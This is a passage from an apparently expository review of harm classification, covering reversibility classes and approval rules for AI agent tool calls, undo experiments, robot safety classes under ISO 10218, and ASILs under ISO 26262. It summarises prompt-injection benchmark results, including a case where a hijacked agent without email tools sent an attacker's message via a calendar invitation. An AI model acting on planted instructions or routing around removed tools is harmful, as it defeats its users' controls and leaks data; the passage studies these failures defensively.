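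| R2, compensable | A known further step makes up for the change at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

Exact restoration, which R1 requires, has three conditions:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
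2. Whoever is responsible for the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A change to a supplier's bank details can meet all three conditions if the accounting system keeps the old account number and the agent can re-enter it. But once the clerk has sent money to the new number, restoring the old one does not bring the money back.

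The most serious effect of an action determines its class. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. Any call the classifier does not recognise is also always R4. An operator can move some actions down to R1 by saving a copy first, but the classifier only checks for confirmation that the copy exists. The operator is responsible for making the copy and restoring it. The classes assume that the tool works as requested, so they don't cover malfunctions.

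Waghmare and Sufi do not offer the classes as a substitute for severity. A compensable action can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. A reviewer therefore needs to know both the action's class and the loss that occurs before intervention.

A registry that applies these classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers puts 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools outside R0, which are the ones that change anything, are in R4. These classifications are draft judgments made with AI assistance, and they describe the tools available, not how often agents use them.

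### How well the labels agree

To compare the registry with MCP's own hints, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes. They classed read-only tools as R0 and other open-world tools as R4. Of the remaining tools, they classed destructive ones as R3 and non-destructive ones as R1. No combination of hints produces R2, because no hint concerns compensation.

They found usable hints for 481 tools, and the two labels differed for 118 of them, or about a quarter. The hints gave the higher class in 85 cases and the lower in 33. If an application relies on the hints and asks for approval from R2 upwards, 61 of the differences affect whether it asks. By the registry's standard, it would ask unnecessarily about 41 tools and fail to ask about 20.

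The overall agreement is misleadingly high because most of the tools only read. The labels matched for just 83 of the 178 tools that the registry lists as changing something. Either set of labels could be wrong in any given case, since nobody has independently checked the registry.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools that included every R1 and R2 tool. He left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of his 148 ratings, 75 (50.7%) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The match rate is also not an estimate of the registry's accuracy, because the sample contains so many tools from the middle classes.

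The ratings matched for 28 of the 34 R0 tools and 30 of the 34 R4 tools, but for only one of the 31 R1 tools. Sufi moved 15 of the other 30 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might have noticed the change and who could reverse it, which are two of the three conditions for R1. A reviewer who claims that an action is restorable should write down the evidence for each condition.

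### Whether the classes catch attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also tested how approval rules based on the classes would have worked on 2,158 recorded agent runs. The runs came from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the material agents read, and tau-squared-bench simulates customer service. Of the runs, 1,209 had no attack. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of the successful attacks to a specific action.

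The main rule, the "session guard", also tracks possible leaks. Once an agent has read any data, every later call that could send data out counts as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list.

| Rule | Approval requests in the 1,209 runs without attacks | Attack actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every change | 1,895 | 18 |
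| Session guard, with web visits counted as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| Session guard, with copies saved before some file edits | 1,903 | 29 |

The session guard caught all 29 attack actions, while the simpler rule of asking before every change caught 18. The guard made only nine more requests than that rule, but all 11 extra catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When web visits counted as ordinary reading, the guard caught the same 18 as the simpler rule and saved four requests out of 1,895. In these runs, the improvement came from tracking where data might go, and grading actions by reversibility made almost no difference.

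Waghmare and Sufi expected fewer interruptions in harmless runs, but they report that the results do not support this. They also point out that a replay cannot show what an agent or its user would have done after a request for approval. All the runs used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old.

### Whether undo works

For a reviewer, the most useful part of *Can You Undo It?* is a set of small experiments in which Waghmare and Sufi took an action and then tried to reverse it.

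| Action | Attempted undo | When it worked | When it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Restore a saved copy | Nobody had edited the file since | A colleague had, and lost their work |
| Save a change in Git, a version-control system | Git's "soft reset" | An ordinary save | During a merge, it lost the record of the merge; after a colleague's later save, it undid that one instead |
| Create a database table | Delete the table | The table was still empty | A colleague had added a row, which vanished; a table with automatic numbering left a trace |
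| Change a database row | Roll back | Never | The change was already permanent |
| Close a browser tab with an unsaved draft | Reopen the tab | Plain text boxes in Chromium and Firefox | Plain text boxes in Safari; rich-text editors in all three |

Several of the failures happened because someone else did legitimate work between the action and the undo. The database table is the worst case because the deletion left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would have passed. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

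More careful methods did better. A merge that compared the saved copy with the current file removed the agent's edit and kept a colleague's change to another paragraph. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Saving a database row's old values before the change allowed them to be restored, with a check that nobody had altered the row since.

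The browser results show why a tool should not be classified by its name. "Close tab" can be harmless or destroy an hour's writing, depending on the browser and how the page stores drafts. When a page saved every keystroke locally, the draft survived in all three browsers.

Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to test particular claims and used only two or four variants of text in each, so their experiments show that an undo command can fail, but not how often. The experiments did not cover people editing at the same time, crashes, or outsiders who had already seen the change.

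### Adding scope and privilege

Two irreversible actions can differ greatly in who they affect. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the worst action an agent took during an attack by its reversibility, scope (whether it affects other people) and privilege (whether it gives someone new access or powers).

| Level | Worst outcome of the run |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect |
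| L1 | The agent tried something harmful, but a control blocked it |
| L2 | A reversible change that affects only the user |
| L3 | An irreversible change that affects only the user |
| L4 | An effect on another party, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | New access or powers for someone |
| L6 | Several harmful actions, each worse than the last |

Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to 410 runs of AgentDojo's office tasks. In one comparison, removing dangerous tools from the agent's list cut the benchmark's attack success rate from 40% to 0%. But one of the 55 runs without those tools reached L4. The agent could no longer send email, so it invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the message there. The benchmark missed this because it checked only for an email. This is a good reason to classify channels by their effects rather than by tool name.

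Three language models graded 188 of the runs from plain descriptions. They mostly agreed with the scale's automatic scoring, but rated all three L6 runs as L4. The study covers one type of attack and one set of tasks, and all the harmful runs came from one cheap model, GPT-4o mini.

The order of the levels is debatable. Any effect on shared data outranks any loss that affects only the user, so moving a shared meeting by five minutes at an attacker's request would score higher than deleting the user's only copy of a thesis. The levels also don't depend on quantity, so a misdirected transfer is L4 whether it is for $50 or $50,000. The scale therefore works better when it supplements a channel's size, rate and delay than when it replaces them.

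### The accounts-payable agent's channels, measured

The table lists these entries for the agent's main channels, using the delays assumed above. The severity levels are for a successful attack.

| | Release a transfer | Edit bank details before the clerk pays | Leave an invoice unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one action | $50,000 | $400,000 | One supplier's deliveries |
| Rate | 25 an hour | 10 payments a month | Up to 25 an hour |
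| Parties affected | The company and one supplier | The company and one supplier | The company and one supplier |
| Delay before intervention | 1 hour | 1 month | Until the supplier complains |
| Loss before intervention | $1.25 million | $4 million | Depends on what the company runs out of |
| Reversibility class | R3, or R4 if the money is gone | R1 until the clerk pays, then as for a transfer | None |
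| Severity level | L4 | L4 | None |

The last column has blanks because both schemes grade the calls an agent makes, and an agent can leave an invoice unpaid without making a call. A reviewer has to assess harm from inaction separately, by working out what would happen if the agent stopped doing its job.

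## Classifying robots by mass, speed, force and space

A robot's class has to depend on how much harm a single movement can do. The main standard for this is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers robots in workplaces closed to the public. ISO revised both parts in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot alone, as a partly completed machine with no tool attached. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application, including the tool, the objects the robot handles and the program it runs.

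### The two robot classes

The 2011 edition set the same requirements for every industrial robot, including the small, light arms that manufacturers later began to sell for work alongside people. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, Class I is for robots so weak that they pose no significant hazard. A robot must meet three limits to qualify, and every other robot is Class II.

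| Property | Class I limit | Warehouse robot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving mass | 10 kg | 30 kg | 3 |
| Top speed of the tool | 250 mm/s | 1,500 mm/s | 6 |
| Maximum force | 50 N | 150 N | 3 |
| Kinetic energy (not a criterion) | 0.31 J | 33.75 J | 108 |

The warehouse robot exceeds all three limits, so it is in Class II. Exceeding one would have been enough.

The energy row is calculated from mass and speed. A robot at the Class I limits has at most ½ × 10 × 0.25² = 0.31 joules, about the energy of a 100 g apple that falls 32 cm. The warehouse robot's 34 joules is about the energy of a 3.4 kg weight that falls a metre. Both figures are upper bounds. Most of the difference comes from the warehouse robot's speed, because energy rises with the square of speed.

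Energy matters when an arm hits someone who is free to move, but an arm that presses someone against a shelf can injure them with its force even at low speed. The standard therefore also needs a limit on force.

For a fixed robot, only the moving parts count toward the mass. If the base also moves in use, the base and its fastenings count too. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, therefore expect most mobile robots to fall into Class II.

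### Why safety functions don't lower the class

A robot's class depends on the most it could do without its safety functions. Suppose an arm weighs 8 kg, presses with at most 40 N, and has motors that can move it at 1 m/s. With a speed limiter set to 250 mm/s, the arm behaves like a Class I robot. If the limiter fails, the arm can move four times as fast as Class I allows, so it belongs in Class II.

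The small motors of a true Class I arm are an inherent limit, one set by what the system can physically or technically do. A speed limiter is an imposed limit, which depends on a control, a rule or an instruction working. Part 1 uses inherent limits to assign the class, and the class then determines how dependable the imposed limits must be. If the speed limiter could lower the class, the reasoning would be circular, because having the limiter would reduce how dependable that limiter had to be.

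The two kinds of limit can differ widely, as they do in an arm sold by Mantis Robotics (2026). The arm moves at up to 10 m/s and needs no fence, because it detects nearby people and adjusts its speed. The company says the arm has 47 safety functions, all certified to performance level d. The arm's top speed is 40 times the Class I limit, so the standard's criteria put it in Class II however well those functions work. People's safety near the arm depends on the functions working, but the classification doesn't mean the arm is unsafe to work beside.

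### The force test and the pain data

In Part 1's test for the 50 N limit, the manufacturer measures the greatest clamping force the arm can exert downwards and sideways. Ferraro and colleagues, who work at Inail, Italy's workplace insurance institute, point out that the standard does not clearly define "clamping force". They interpret it as the force in the worst case, in which the arm traps part of the body and keeps pressing.

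A force of 50 N is about the weight of a 5 kg bag. The limit comes from a University of Mainz study of when contact first becomes painful, which used a device with a flat metal surface of 1.4 cm² and rounded edges. According to Ferraro and colleagues, 50 N is below the pain threshold for every body part tested. Since pain normally starts before injury, this is a cautious limit for a blunt surface.

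The same force hurts more over a smaller area, so the test also has to specify a contact area. A force of 50 N over 0.5 cm² produces a pressure of 100 N/cm². Ferraro and colleagues report that this is also below the pain thresholds. The same force over the Mainz device's 1.4 cm² would produce about 36 N/cm².

It is not certain which area applies, because the final draft that Ferraro and colleagues examined specified at least 0.5 cm² in the test procedure but 1 cm² in a table. They asked for the published standard to clarify this. A reviewer who receives a Class I certificate should check which area the manufacturer used.

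### What each class requires

The class determines how dependable the robot's safety functions must be. They need at least performance level (PL) b or safety integrity level (SIL) 1 in a Class I robot, and usually PL d or SIL 2 in a Class II robot. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 defines the performance levels and sets a range of failure rates for each.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure, in nonstop use | Corresponding SIL |
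|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

A dangerous failure means that the safety function would not work if someone needed it. It does not always cause an accident, since there may be nobody near the robot at the time. In a fleet of 1,000 robots running nonstop for a year, about 88 protective stops will fail this way if they are at the weak end of PL b, and about nine if they are at the weak end of PL d.

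The levels also affect the hardware. The 2011 edition required PL d with a two-channel design, in which one fault cannot disable the function. The new edition also accepts PL d with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 258 years. Ferraro and colleagues explain that this permits a simpler design that relies on regular self-tests. A single channel with no monitoring can achieve PL b.

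Although Class I robots have an easier target, the revision as a whole requires more of manufacturers. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

### The risk graph

Engineers can work out the performance level that a particular safety function needs from a risk graph in ISO 13849-1. It asks three questions about the hazard:

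- Severity: would the injury be slight and normally heal, or would it be permanent or fatal?
- Exposure: are people in danger seldom and briefly, or often or for long periods? The standard suggests treating more than once every 15 minutes as often.
- Avoidance: could a person escape the harm under some conditions, or hardly ever?

| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance hardly possible |
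|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom | PL a | PL b |
| Slight | Often | PL b | PL c |
| Serious | Seldom | PL c | PL d |
| Serious | Often | PL d | PL e |

The required level rises by two steps if the injury could be serious, by one step if people are often exposed to the hazard, and by one step if they are unlikely to be able to avoid it. Car makers ask three similar questions to assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

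Suppose the warehouse robot's arm could hit a worker. A blow to the head could do permanent damage, so the injury is rated serious. Workers pass the robot many times an hour, so exposure is frequent. If they can see the arm and have room to step back, avoidance is possible, and the protective stop needs PL d.

Reviewers can disagree about these answers. At 1.5 m/s the arm travels 75 cm in half a second, so one reviewer might decide that nobody in a narrow aisle could get out of the way, and the stop would then need PL e. Another might expect nothing worse than bruises in a wide aisle and arrive at PL b. The maximum failure rate for PL b is 100 times that for PL e, so a reviewer should record the reason for each answer.

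Part 2 reduces this variation by giving default levels for individual safety functions. IBF Solutions lists four:

| Safety function | Default level |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function, which permits motion only while a person holds a switch in position | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

A designer can depart from a default only with a more thorough, documented risk assessment. The emergency stop probably has a lower default because it is a backup that works only if someone presses it. The reduced-speed function limits a Class II robot to the same speed as a Class I robot, but it needs PL d because the motors could go faster.

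### Maximum, restricted and operating space

The class takes no account of where a robot can reach. For that, robot engineers distinguish three spaces, each inside the one before:

- The maximum space is everywhere that the moving parts, the tool and the object in its grip could go.
- The restricted space is the part of the maximum space to which limiting devices confine the robot.
- The operating space is the part of the restricted space that the robot uses when it runs its program.

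For example, an arm with a reach of 1 metre that can turn a full circle sweeps over 3.14 m² of floor. If steel blocks limit it to a half-turn, its restricted space covers 1.57 m². If its program only moves goods between two shelves a quarter-turn apart, its operating space covers about 0.79 m².

Someone standing in the restricted space but outside the operating space is still in danger, because a fault or a new program could send the arm there. Fences and scanners therefore have to guard the whole restricted space.

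ISO lists four ways to limit a robot's motion: mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic. A strong enough steel block works even if the control software fails. A software boundary depends on sensors, code and brakes, so the reviewer needs to know its performance level. Dynamic limiting changes the boundary during operation, for example by keeping the arm away from a shelf while a worker refills it.

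A mobile base makes the maximum space much larger. The warehouse robot's maximum space is all the floor it can drive to, plus the reach of its arm. If only a boundary on its digital map keeps it out of the staff canteen, the canteen is in its maximum space. A locked door or a step too high for its wheels would be a firmer limit.

### A weak arm with a dangerous tool

Class I describes an arm with nothing in its grip, but a weak arm can still hold a knife or a welding torch. A force of 50 N on a 1 mm² blade tip produces a pressure of 5,000 N/cm², 50 times the pressure in the force test. Ferraro and colleagues warn that the tool can change the performance level a robot needs, and that welding and inspection differ greatly. PL b may be too low for a Class I arm in a high-risk job.

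Part 2 deals with this by rating the application instead of the arm. ISO contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. A rating based only on the load's weight could rank the tissues as more dangerous. ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be safe for people to share.

Part 2 limits both pressure and force in applications where the robot may touch people. IBF Solutions explains that the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on tools and workpieces, while the force limits usually matter for broad contact, such as with a padded arm. The standard also distinguishes contact that traps part of the body from contact that pushes it aside.

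The integrator, the company that installs the robot, must achieve the performance level (PL) that the application needs. A tool with a higher PL cannot always make up for a robot with a lower one. For example, Ferraro and colleagues describe a protective stop that combines a PL b stop in the robot with a PL c stop in the tool. If both must work for the system to stop, the whole function reaches PL b at most. To reach a higher level, the integrator can use a robot with better components and self-tests, or add an independent safety function outside the robot, such as a PL d function in the gripper for keeping hold of the load.

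A Class I label therefore saves the integrator the most effort when the task is also low-risk. Ferraro and colleagues would like ISO to identify some scenarios that are safe by design, perhaps by adding criteria to the classification. They also note that the standard does not specify which features make a Class I robot suitable for high-risk work. ISO accepts that applications vary too much to list every significant hazard in advance, so a complete set of safe and unsafe scenarios is unlikely.

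### Mobile, personal-care and balancing robots

ISO 10218 includes arms on mobile platforms, but other standards cover driverless vehicles, robots that serve the public and robots that balance.

| Kind of robot | Standard | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms, fixed or on a mobile platform | ISO 10218 | Published in 2025 |
| Driverless industrial trucks | ISO 3691-4 | Published |
| Other industrial mobile robots | A new standard | Working draft |
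| Personal-care and other service robots | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition published, replacement at final-draft stage |
| Balancing robots in industry | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft |

Since 7 September 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) has allowed manufacturers who follow the new ISO 10218 to presume that they meet the safety requirements in the Machinery Directive that the standard covers. The list of standards that supports this presumption lapses on 20 January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the directive.

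The replacement for the personal-care standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial robots. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, and it was still in the approval phase in June 2026.

Cutting the power to an ordinary robot arm normally makes it safe once its brakes engage, but cutting the power to a balancing robot, such as a two-legged humanoid, can make it fall over. A 60 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor can release about 530 joules in a fall, nearly 16 times the warehouse robot's maximum kinetic energy. A speed limit would not prevent this, because the humanoid can fall from a standstill.

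ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. It excludes robots in homes and robots that people ride, wear or steer. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and hope to publish it around May 2028.

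Manufacturers are releasing humanoids before the ISO standard is ready. More than 140 Chinese companies released over 330 humanoid models in 2025, according to Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI*. China introduced its own standards framework in February 2026, and one of its six parts covers safety and ethics. Until the ISO standard is ready, a reviewer of an industrial humanoid can use the force limits and the risk graph from existing standards, but has to assess falls separately.

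### When a language model chooses the motions

A language model that chooses a robot's motions does not change the robot's class, because the mass and motors stay the same, as do the maximum and restricted spaces. The operating space and the Part 2 rating are harder to establish because they depend on the robot's program. If workers instruct the robot in ordinary language, nobody knows in advance everything it will do, so a reviewer should assume that it may use its whole restricted space and pick up anything within reach.

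*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for household robots. Safety engineers normally start with a fixed list of a machine's functions and ask how each could cause harm, but a robot that accepts any spoken request has no such list. ARGOS instead uses a language model to identify hazards from the request itself.

Suppose someone asks the robot to deliver hot soup while a child is playing. The software picks out terms such as "child" and "delivery" and looks them up in a set of rules written by experts. The rules describe physical properties, such as that children move suddenly and that a delivery has to stay stable. The language model then works out how up to three of these factors could combine to cause harm. Here, the child could run in front of the robot, causing an emergency stop that spills the soup and scalds the child.

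In the second stage, the model receives the robot's physical limits and the relevant safety standards, and writes a requirement that engineers can test. For the soup, it requires gentler braking whenever the robot carries something hot, because an instant stop, the usual protection against a collision, would cause the injury. In another example, a robot carries a rose near a balloon. An ordinary language model proposed a speed limit, but thorns can burst a balloon at any speed, so ARGOS proposed a limit on force.

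Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios. Three reviewers with backgrounds in safety-critical systems rated a sample of 108 scenarios from three methods, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated each scenario from 1 to 10 on how well it revealed rare or hidden risks.

| Method | Reviewers' average score |
|---|---|
| ARGOS | 7.3 |
| Language model alone | 6.4 |
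| Language model told to reason through the physics step by step | 5.3 |

The step-by-step method did worst partly because it repeated itself, in one case describing six variations of the same slipping hazard. The expert rules seem to have helped more than extra reasoning did.

The evidence for the written requirements is weaker because another language model scored them, and a language model rated the hazard scenarios about 1.5 points higher than the human reviewers did. The requirements scored 7.97 with the text of the safety standards and 7.85 without it, a negligible difference given how much individual scores varied.

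None of these scores measures what share of the real hazards ARGOS finds, because there is no complete list of hazards to compare its results with. Chen and colleagues intend ARGOS to assist experts, not replace them. A reviewer could use such a tool to find hazards that a person might miss, but would still need limits that hold for requests nobody foresaw. For the warehouse robot, that means keeping knives, chemicals and hot liquids out of its restricted space as well as limiting its speed and force.

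## Classifying vehicle functions by severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers classify each function of a car, such as steering or braking, by what could happen if it failed in a particular driving situation. Their main standard is ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles. Mass, speed and force can separate a weak robot from a dangerous one, but they would not separate one car from another, because nearly every car is heavy and fast enough to kill.

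ISO 26262 is narrower than its title, "Functional safety", might suggest. Schildbach (2018) points out in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the standard counts only injury to people as harm, not damage to property, including the car itself. It also covers only malfunctions, so it does not apply if someone gets hurt while a function is doing exactly what its designers intended.

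The 2018 edition is still current. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, a 12-week ballot on one part of the third edition opens on 14 October 2026, so the new edition is unlikely to appear before 2027, the year that UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted.

### The hazard analysis

An engineer reaches a class in six steps:

1. Define the function at the level of the whole vehicle, including its normal behaviour and its limits.
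2. List the ways it could malfunction.
3. Combine each malfunction with driving situations. A combination that could injure someone is a hazardous event.
4. Rate the event's severity, exposure and controllability.
5. Look up the class for those ratings. It is either an integrity level from ASIL A to ASIL D or "quality management" (QM), which means that normal engineering practice is enough.
6. Write a safety goal for every event that has an ASIL, such as "the car must not steer itself out of its lane".

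Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) followed this process for the US road-safety regulator in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. Lane centring steers a car continuously to keep it in its lane. The researchers divided the system into 24 smaller functions and applied the same seven prompts to each. For example, the function that calculates how hard to steer could fail to calculate anything, produce too much or too little steering, work only intermittently, steer the wrong way, steer when there is no need, or get stuck on one value.

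This produced a list of 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could endanger someone. Many different faults have the same effect on the car, so those 113 led to only five hazards, such as leaving the lane because of too much steering. Becker and colleagues caution that the list is not exhaustive and depends on the analyst's judgement.

### The three ratings and their sum

| Rating | Severity: the worst likely injury | Exposure: time spent in the situation | Controllability: drivers who could avoid the harm |
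|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Almost none | Practically all |
| 1 | Light or moderate | Very little | At least 99% |
| 2 | Severe, but survival is probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% |
| 3 | Fatal, or survival is uncertain | 1% to 10% | Under 90% |
| 4 | Not used | Over 10% | Not used |

Engineers write these ratings as S0 to S3, E0 to E4 and C0 to C3. The percentages come from the standard's guidance. For situations that last only a moment, engineers can base the exposure rating on frequency instead of duration. E4 then means the situation occurs on almost every drive, E3 about once a month or more, and E2 a few times a year.

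Exposure measures how often the situation arises, not how often the function fails. The failure rate does not affect the choice of class, because the class determines how rare the failure has to be.

Schildbach gives a rule that reproduces the standard's table. If any rating is zero, the class is QM. Otherwise, the sum of the three ratings determines the class. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything less is QM.

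| Severity + exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | B | C | D |
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 5 | QM | A | B |
| 4 | QM | QM | A |
| 3 or less | QM | QM | QM |

Of the 36 combinations without a zero, 18 are QM and only one is ASIL D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists typical ratings of ASIL D for an airbag that goes off by itself and for some kinds of unwanted steering, ASIL B for failed brake lights, and ASIL A for the loss of the rear lights on both sides.

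Adding the ratings works because each step in exposure or controllability stands for roughly a factor of ten, so adding steps is like multiplying probabilities. The limits for components that already have a record of use also change by a factor of ten per level. Schildbach lists them as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 incidents per billion hours for ASIL D, C, B and A.

The target for new hardware is 10 dangerous random failures per billion hours at ASIL D and 100 at B and C. If a million cars each run 300 hours a year, that allows about three failures a year across the fleet at ASIL D and 30 at B or C. Software doesn't wear out or fail at random, so its ASIL instead determines how strictly developers must specify, write and check it.

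Rating severity, exposure and controllability takes judgement, even though the table then fixes the result. Still, the two engineers who reviewed each of the 3,000 industrial cases in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) agreed on about 90% of their annotations, and a third engineer resolved the rest.

The highest severity class, S3, applies whether a fault could kill one driver or 40 bus passengers. The class also does not depend on how many vehicles could fail at once, which matters when a manufacturer sends the same software update to a million cars.

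### One steering function, with and without a torque cap

Suppose a lane-centring system suddenly steers hard in the wrong direction on a motorway. Leaving the lane at that speed could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Many drivers spend more than 10% of their driving time on motorways, so the exposure is E4. If the steering motor is stronger than the driver, most people couldn't correct the car in time, so the controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. The steering manufacturer JTEKT gives electric power steering the same three ratings.

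Now suppose the system can never apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque, or turning force. Becker and colleagues give this as an example of a limit that a driver could overpower by hand. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 cm, that torque is a pull of 16 N at the rim, about the weight of a 1.6 kg bag. If at least 99% of drivers could hold the car in its lane against that pull, the event is C1, the total falls to 8, and the class is ASIL B. If tests showed that only 95% could, the event would be C2 and the class would be ASIL C.

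| | No cap, driver holding the wheel | 3 Nm cap, driver holding the wheel | 3 Nm cap, no driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C3 | C1 | C3 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Class | ASIL D | ASIL B | ASIL D |

The cap lowers the class by limiting what the system can do to the car, without improving the software. It also makes the system less useful, because a weaker system can't follow such sharp curves, as Becker and colleagues note.

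Engineers can take a cap into account only if it lies outside the function they are rating. They have to rate the function as if its own safety mechanisms did not exist, for the same reason that a speed limiter can't put a robot in Class I. Becker and colleagues treat calculating the torque limit as one of the lane-centring controller's functions, list seven ways it can go wrong, and define the hazard of excessive steering without assuming any limit.

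An external cap could be inherent or imposed. It is inherent if the steering motor is too weak to produce more than 3 Nm, and imposed if a separate steering unit rejects any larger request. The steering unit's check would have to meet ASIL D, since nothing else would prevent the original hazard.

### When nobody is driving

In the last column of the table, the driver has let go of the wheel. The steering has the same reach as before, but nobody can resist it, so the class returns to ASIL D. The class therefore depends on autonomy through the controllability rating. Schildbach expects that rating to rise to C3 for most functions of a self-driving car, which pushes most of the safety goals into the high ASILs.

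Because every serious event is then C3, the controllability rating no longer distinguishes a car that fails gently from one that swerves without warning. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes restoring some of that information by measuring, among other things, how predictably the vehicle behaves. Engineers would record the results of fault tests and observer studies as evidence for the rating. A worse score could never lower the ASIL. This research proposal is not part of the standard.

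Removing the driver causes a second problem. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes a function becomes safe when it switches off. That assumption holds for lane centring with an attentive driver, who takes over. A car with no driver has to keep steering after a fault, much as a balancing robot has to stay upright.

### Splitting an ASIL between two parts

Meeting ASIL D in every component would be expensive and may be impossible for some software. ISO 26262 therefore allows ASIL decomposition, in which two parts share a requirement at lower levels. Each part must be able to meet the requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent.

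| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
| C | C + QM, or B + A |
| B | B + QM, or A + A |
| A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, every split adds up to the original level.

In the steering example, the requirement never to exceed 3 Nm is ASIL D. The steering unit can guarantee this by itself, so for this requirement the unit is ASIL D and the lane-centring software is QM. But the software can steer the wrong way with less than 3 Nm, and that hazard is ASIL B. A component has to meet the highest level among its requirements, so the software needs ASIL B overall.

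The benefit of such a split depends mostly on the parts failing independently. Suppose each of two parts fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both parts fail together on one trip in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as a common power supply, both fail together on about one trip in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

Independence is hard to achieve in software. Schildbach cites research in which separate teams wrote the same program and tended to make the same mistakes. Two neural networks trained on the same recordings may well share weaknesses too.

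Modern cars also put many functions on one computer. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) describes designs that run emergency braking and entertainment on the same hardware. Unless the designers can show that one program can't interfere with another, all the software on that computer, including the entertainment software, has to meet the highest ASIL present. Schildbach lists the usual protections: hardware that stops programs from overwriting each other's memory, a watchdog that keeps each task on schedule, and checks on messages between computers.

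### Levels of driving automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines a different, widely known scale for cars, the levels from 0 to 5. These levels describe who does the driving, not how much harm a failure could do.

| Level | Steering and speed control | Monitoring the road | Fallback after a failure | Conditions |
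|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Any |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

The levels apply only to sustained driving. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only briefly and leaves the driver's role unchanged, although a brake failure could easily be rated ASIL D.

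A level also describes how the manufacturer intends the driver and the car to divide the work of driving. SAE International states that testing a car cannot reveal this intention. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. A reviewer who reads "Level 2" therefore knows that someone is supposed to be watching the road, but not whether that person is doing so.

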